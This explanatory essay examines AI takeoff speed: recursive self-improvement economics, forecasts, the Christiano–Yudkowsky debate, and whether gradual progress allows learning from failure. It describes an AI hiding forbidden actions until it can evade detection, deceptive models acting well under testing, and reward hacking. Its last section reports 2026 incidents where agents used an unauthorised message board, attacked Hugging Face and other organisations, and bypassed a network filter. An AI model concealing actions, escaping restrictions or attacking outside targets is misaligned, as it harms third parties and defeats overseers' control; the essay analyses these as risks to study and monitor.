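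The cycles could also get longer. If each improvement takes 25% more work than the last, and each improved AI makes researchers only 10% more productive, each cycle takes 1.25/1.10 times as long as the one before. A 12-month cycle would be followed by one of nearly 14 months. Progress would slow down even though AI was helping to build its successor. To shorten each cycle by a fifth, AI would have to make researchers about 56% more productive each time.

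The best-known forecast built on this loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. *AI 2027* measures AI's help as a multiplier on the speed of research. It predicted that an AI that outperforms a company's best programmers would make algorithmic progress about five times as fast, and that one that outperforms the best researchers would make it about 25 times as fast, fitting a year of ordinary progress into about two weeks. These multipliers include the time spent waiting for experiments, which is why an AI that programs far faster than people speeds up the whole process only fivefold.

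In the scenario, the superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027 and the superhuman researcher later that year. Some members of the group that wrote it already thought somewhat later dates were more likely. In December 2025 the group published a new model that predicted full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier. The forecasts are sensitive to how much partial automation speeds up research, and only AI companies have direct measurements of that.

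### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Its staff wrote all their code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit entire files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, repeats Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the coding agent Claude Code appeared. Anthropic also reports that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

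These figures are self-reported, and they measure code rather than progress. AI can write a lot of code that a careful engineer would have made shorter or never written. Even if the code is good, people still have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them. If a researcher spends half her time coding, eliminating all of that work only doubles her output.

Some of the other company figures are closer to research. Staff Anthropic surveyed for its report on Claude Mythos Preview thought the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. The companies report that recent models generally beat people who spend 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but often fail at complicated debugging.

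OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth suggests that researchers find these systems much more useful than before, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks, described earlier, are more informative.

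People are often bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a reason to distrust the fourfold figure. In METR's early 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

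### Is the loop strong enough?

People often call this loop *recursive self-improvement*. Two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain in a 2026 note for METR that the term has several meanings. Some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself without human help. To avoid this confusion, Tom Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed the same, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*.

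In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, which would certainly lead to an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues show that this doesn't follow, since ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration has three factors:

r × e × s > 1

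Here *r* is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, *e* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on Epoch's Capabilities Index, and *s* is the number of index points a model gains when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7 (one unit of the natural logarithm).

They estimate that efficiency and effort had both been tripling every year, so *r* is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. From the relation between computation and index scores, they put *s* at 6.5. The condition then becomes

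e > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Gaining one index point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and research effort has historically had to grow as fast as efficiency to keep progress steady. So if a model that is one point better makes research less than about 15% more productive, progress slows unless the company hires people or buys chips.

To estimate *e*, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume that AI gave little or no help at the start of this period, and take Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain as the result by its end. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

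4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9% per point

This is below the threshold even with the fourfold gain, which they think is very likely an overestimate. To reach 15% per point over the same period, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

The result is reassuring but fragile. An average over 16 points hides any recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points would be worth 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and estimates of that vary widely. It falls to about 9%, the same as the estimated benefit, if the yearly gain is sixfold, as Epoch estimates, instead of threefold. It falls to about 7% with another published estimate of tenfold a year. METR calls the calibration "very loose" in its note and says it cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

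METR's October finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up doesn't settle the question either, because AI companies were also adding staff and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier AI companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the world's supply of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. The loop could be speeding up progress without being able to sustain the acceleration alone.

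### What could stop it

Experiments are the most obvious bottleneck. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. If testing good ideas requires large experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Economists have tried to measure how easily more researchers can substitute for more experimental computing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

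The loop may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that process's computation, the total would only halve. Some improvements also have a limit. Software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. In such cases AI could cause a burst of progress that soon fades, much as the part that is hardest to improve eventually accounts for most of a product's cost.

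A lasting acceleration might also be narrow. AI is best at tasks with quick, clear measures of success, such as optimizing a training program. Cunningham and colleagues think rapid progress in algorithms, coding and mathematics could come well before similar progress in messier work. But a narrow system might discover something with much broader uses, such as a method that lets a model learn efficiently from a few examples while it works.

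Outside the laboratory there is a slower feedback loop, in which better AI brings in money that pays for more chips. Shortages of power or capital can interrupt this loop, as can politics. The paper cites *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Better data could resolve much of this uncertainty. One of the numbers the economists need most is how much companies spend running AI for their own research, and there are no public figures on it. A company could also test the loop directly by giving a newer model to randomly chosen research teams and comparing how much they achieve with what the other teams achieve.

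### What expert panels expect

Forecasts differ partly because people are predicting different events. In METR's August 2025 panel study, experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other forecasting questions) forecast the acceleration itself, measured by growth in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with the efficiency of the methods. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Nine months later, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI would be able to build its own successor without help. An AI could do that without tripling the growth rate of effective compute, so the forecasts don't directly contradict each other, but Clark was clearly more confident.

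Surveys of AI researchers give later dates, but Sarma and colleagues report that the median dates moved earlier between two surveys a year apart, by 13 years for machines that outperform people at every task and by 48 years for the full automation of labour.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | AI that does virtually any mental task at human cost or less | 8% by 2036; 20% by 2100 |
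| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023 | AGI working on a large scale for under $25 an hour | 0.4% by 2043 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| METR's experts, 2025 | Growth of effective compute triples | 20% by 2029 |
| METR's superforecasters, 2025 | Growth of effective compute triples | 8% by 2029 |
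| Prediction markets, early 2026 | AGI, with varying definitions | Central estimates in the 2030s |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |

Sarma and colleagues see the shift to earlier dates as a fairly strong signal because surveys, markets and models based on computing all show it. I give that agreement less weight because the people behind all three watched the same chatbots improve and probably read each other's forecasts.

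Asking about the same event in different words can also move the survey dates by 10 to 15 years. The researchers answered in 2023, before the first reasoning models, so 2047 is a poor guide to what they would say now.

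## Whether AI will arrive gradually and allow learning from failure

Forecasters could agree on a date for AGI and still disagree about whether it will arrive gradually or suddenly. If AI improves in small steps, developers can correct a weak system's failures and apply what they learn to a stronger one, as the Wright brothers did with their gliders. After a single large jump, the first system to fail badly may already be too powerful to correct.

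In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether AI would arrive gradually. As Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which people improve many technologies over decades and each one leads to others. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to rewrite its own program would probably either run out of improvements quickly or become enormously powerful.

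### The case for gradual progress

It is usually easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people want it, and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will probably build the worse version first. Christiano (2018) applied this argument to AI in *Takeoff speeds*. He expected someone to build a very powerful AI that already transforms the world before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one.

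He turned this into a prediction about the economy. World output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At 3% growth a year, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four takes

2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19% a year

Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano imagined AI doubling the speed of AI research, doubling it again six months later, and again three months after that. He claims that the intermediate stages will exist, even if they are short.

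*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* also distinguishes continuous progress from slow progress. Continuous progress may even bring superhuman AI sooner, because AI that helps a little with research arrives before AI that helps a lot and can speed up its development. The essay identifies two situations in which technologies jump. In one, few people are working on the problem, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wrights did. In the other, nothing works until all the parts are in place, as with the atomic bomb. Guns fit neither situation and developed gradually, from the arquebus to muskets and rifles. The fifteenth-century arquebus hit harder than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower and much less accurate.

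AI now attracts too much money for the first situation to apply, so the dispute is mostly about the second, and about whether general intelligence needs a last part that makes everything else work.

AI Impacts starts from its finding that large jumps are rare and looks for reasons to treat AGI as an exception. One proposed reason is that a company can copy a finished AGI onto a huge number of computers, but this is true of any software. A new audio player spreads to millions of machines without causing a jump, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts gives a similar answer about AI that improves itself, which is that feedback loops are common but rarely run fast enough for long enough to dominate everything else.

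A reader of the 2021 debates went through the histories of 50 technologies and judged that 24% had a big jump at some point. Rohin Shah found that figure reasonable, apart from some quibbles, but put the chance of a big jump in AI well below 5%, before allowing for mistakes in his own reasoning. He argued that the AI field is more than 60 years old and has nothing like the new physics behind the atomic bomb. The forecast also concerns a jump near human-level ability, which is less likely than a jump somewhere in a technology's whole history. These adjustments are sensible, but they are judgments about AI, so forecasters who start from the base rate still need a view of how AI works.

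### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems will come first, but he denies that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment of humans, but they don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. In the year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so usefulness could change abruptly as a side effect. AI companies work on usefulness directly, he argues, so they should make the intermediate gains. Yudkowsky replies that this doesn't explain how a small genetic change made one species so much more capable in so many areas at once. He argues that if such a change could arise by chance in evolution, AI researchers could come across one too.

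The human case shows that large effects can follow from small changes in a brain. It is weaker evidence about timing, because humans had modern brains for a very long time before they built anything like a rocket, and much of what they eventually achieved came from language and accumulated knowledge. AI Impacts also raises this possibility.

Yudkowsky argues, without relying on evolution, that an AI's behaviour could change as abruptly as a nuclear pile does when it becomes critical. Suppose an AI wants to do something its operators would forbid. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, it behaves well because it would probably get caught, but a slightly more capable AI that can hide everything doesn't have that reason to wait. The weaker AI's operators therefore see no failure they could learn from.

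He also doubts that economic changes will provide a warning. Companies could build excellent translators or driverless cars, but trade barriers and regulators could still keep them from changing much. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters if approval takes months. World output could stay on its usual path until an AI in a laboratory became so powerful that such obstacles no longer constrained it.

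### Choosing the graph afterwards

Even if progress looks smooth in retrospect, that doesn't mean anyone could have used the trend in advance. Yudkowsky points out that somebody can always draw a straight line afterwards, once they know which graph to draw. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* gives the example of perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text. It equals

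perplexity = e^loss

where the loss is the average penalty described earlier. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which roughly means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Researchers can extend the trend in perplexity quite easily. But nobody knew beforehand what perplexity a model would need to play chess at a given level, and nobody knows what level would make one dangerous.

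Christiano prefers measures closer to useful work, such as the quality of an AI's output in some field for a fixed amount of investment. METR's time horizons are closer to this than perplexity is, but they don't show at what point a system becomes dangerous. A forecaster could correctly predict the length of tasks an AI will complete next year and still be badly wrong about the consequences.

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept claiming that events supported him without making predictions that could fail. They eventually found that they disagreed about whether AI would be capable of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. By early 2022, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem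 in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky had thought this twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, a modest shift from one event. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any that AI had solved. If the set of problems had been slightly harder, the same models could have missed gold.

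AI coding has progressed more as Christiano expected. In 2021 he predicted bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before anything more drastic happened. Yudkowsky expected "various jumps" in the ability of Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Measured progress since then has been fairly smooth, with only a small jump when reasoning models arrived. This is good evidence that current methods improve gradually, but it doesn't test Yudkowsky's claim about a threshold that no system has reached.

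Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes like this one are mainly about the history of technology rather than the machines. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". The two camps disagree about whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run. Engineering knowledge alone can't settle these questions, so Fisher and Severini want people with other expertise to take part.

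One example of a risky extrapolation comes from the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a general "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal production doubled. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects humans and AI to merge in the 2040s, makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but says that one that improves faster then takes over. Both men had to decide which separate trends to count as a single trend.

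Fisher and Severini are right that much of the disagreement comes from beliefs about history, but they go too far in calling it subjective. Christiano and Yudkowsky turned part of their disagreement into probabilities, and one of them had given a higher probability to what then happened. However, the predictions that are easiest to settle are often the least informative about a sudden jump.

### Slow adoption

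Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI could improve quickly and still change society slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

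In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan argues that each stage has its own speed limits and that the full effects will take decades. Factories adopted electricity slowly because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought only a small gain. To get most of the benefit, owners had to rearrange whole buildings and change how people worked.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic in the United States has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists. We can't generalize from one large hospital to the whole profession, but Hinton had clearly confused an AI that reads scans with one that does a radiologist's job, and he has withdrawn the prediction.

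*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis as the claim that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. Regulators, employers and users therefore have many opportunities to intervene, and they can worry less about how fast capabilities grow. The guide concedes that "normal" is misleading, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't mean that adapting to AI will be easy. They would have preferred the title *AI as Technology* but thought it would not convey their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence.

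Some critics accept that adoption may be slow but not that this will let society learn from failure. oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the effects may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't make AI similar to earlier technologies. Yudkowsky expects bureaucracy to slow adoption, but he argues that if institutions keep useful AI out of the economy while laboratories keep improving it, the public will see less of what is coming.

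*Lab vs. Life* focuses on whether slow deployment also slows invention. Waymo, for instance, discovered only after parking many of its cars together at night that they honked at one another and kept the neighbours awake. If most improvements depend on discoveries made through deployment, developers can't get far ahead of their users. This seems right for driving and probably for much office work, but wrong for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer within seconds. AI research lies in between, so slow adoption elsewhere gives only limited protection against fast progress inside AI companies.

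### What learning from failure requires

OpenAI has a policy of gradual release. Because it feared misuse, it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, starting with the smallest. Its February 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that releasing a series of stronger systems gives institutions time to adapt and lets the company learn quickly from experience. Many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because a long delay would let computing power accumulate and make a later jump larger. The company also said it would change its approach if the dangers of release outweighed the benefits.

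In March 2025 OpenAI tied this policy to gradual progress. It wrote that if AGI came in one jump, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution, as it had treated GPT-2. It argued that if AGI is instead one point in a series, developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before. Learning this way works only if somebody notices the failures, everyone survives them, and the company corrects their causes.

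In his 2022 essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that if ordinary trial and error works on AI, people will probably use it and be fine, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. His examples include progress so rapid that it leaves no time for a second attempt, and a deceptive AI that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards.

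Other failures can occur without rapid progress or deception. In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The design works, but nobody thinks to ask whether it also makes bombs easy to build. Training on people's ratings has a related weakness, because it rewards answers that look good to the raters even if those answers have faults the raters can't see.

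Suppose that a model has 100 faults, of which testers can see 80. After enough rounds of repair they see none, but 20 remain. Raters who reward a clean appearance may even have made those 20 harder to find. More rounds of the same testing will not reveal them, although a new kind of test might. Similarly, some side effects of medical treatments appear years later, and doctors have found many of them by following patients for longer.

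Yudkowsky argues that people have to get the first dangerously capable AI right on the "first critical try", because a serious mistake would leave nobody to make a second one. He and Nate Soares restated this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can experiment with an AI before it is able to kill everyone, but once it is able to, a failure could do so, and no earlier test will have been carried out under quite the same conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't bring back for repairs.

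Spaceflight offers some support for both sides. The Saturn V's success and the N1's failures suggest that ground tests can prepare engineers for a first attempt. But an AI system, unlike a rocket, might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Christiano replies that researchers can still learn before the critical try, even if they have to succeed on it. They can produce *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the intended task, in systems too weak to do much harm, and then measure whether a remedy works. If deceptive AI turns out to be a real problem, he thinks there is a better than even chance that they can study it in the same way. That is a reasonable hope, but it leaves a large chance that they can't.

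Gradual progress also makes the critical try less distinct. If this year's model is only slightly stronger than last year's, developers can learn from a recent, similar system and perhaps use it to monitor the new one. But a small gain in ability could still bring a large change in behaviour, as in Yudkowsky's example of concealment. How reassuring gradual progress is depends mainly on whether dangerous behaviour appears in a weak form first.

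### The failures of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but METR's investigation, published that August, found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how they would be scored.

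The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI concluded on the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. Some of those tests dated back to April, at least three months before the disclosure.

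These failures count against the claim that risks arise only at deployment, because they happened while the companies were testing their models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that giving an agent access to the internet is a kind of deployment. But then much deployment happens inside AI companies, where outside regulators and customers have little chance to intervene.

The companies did respond. OpenAI's September account, *Path to Astra*, describes a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September it promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

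On 20 September, about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training bypassed a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

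Stopping a release because of a bad test result is the kind of correction OpenAI promises in its policy. In 2021 Yudkowsky doubted that alarm would lead to useful action, pointing out that governments were alarmed by Covid and still did not rush to build more vaccine factories. This time companies gave up training time and a planned product. But they decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and the agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary.

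It is less clear that they fixed the underlying problem. The September incident shows that the first round of changes did not stop agents from getting round restrictions. The Next Web reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with its hacking safeguards switched off. In simulation, the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The test was deliberately permissive, so these rates don't show how often the released model would misbehave, but they do suggest that a stronger model can show a known fault more often than its predecessor.

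Pauses can also make progress less gradual. Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research and then one day changed their minds, because they would start with much better systems than they had when they first refused. A two-week pause is too short for this to matter much, but it might matter after a pause of several years, unless developers used the time to improve safety and returned to full speed in stages.

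The 2026 incidents were survivable, and they left plenty of evidence, including tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. A more capable system might leave much less. We also know only about the failures that somebody found, so we can't tell from the record what share went unnoticed. Companies could estimate that share for some kinds of failure by planting hidden faults in a model and asking a team that doesn't know what was planted to look for them. If the team misses them, the monitoring is inadequate. Even if it finds them, faults that people know how to plant may be easier to find than those a more capable AI develops on its own.
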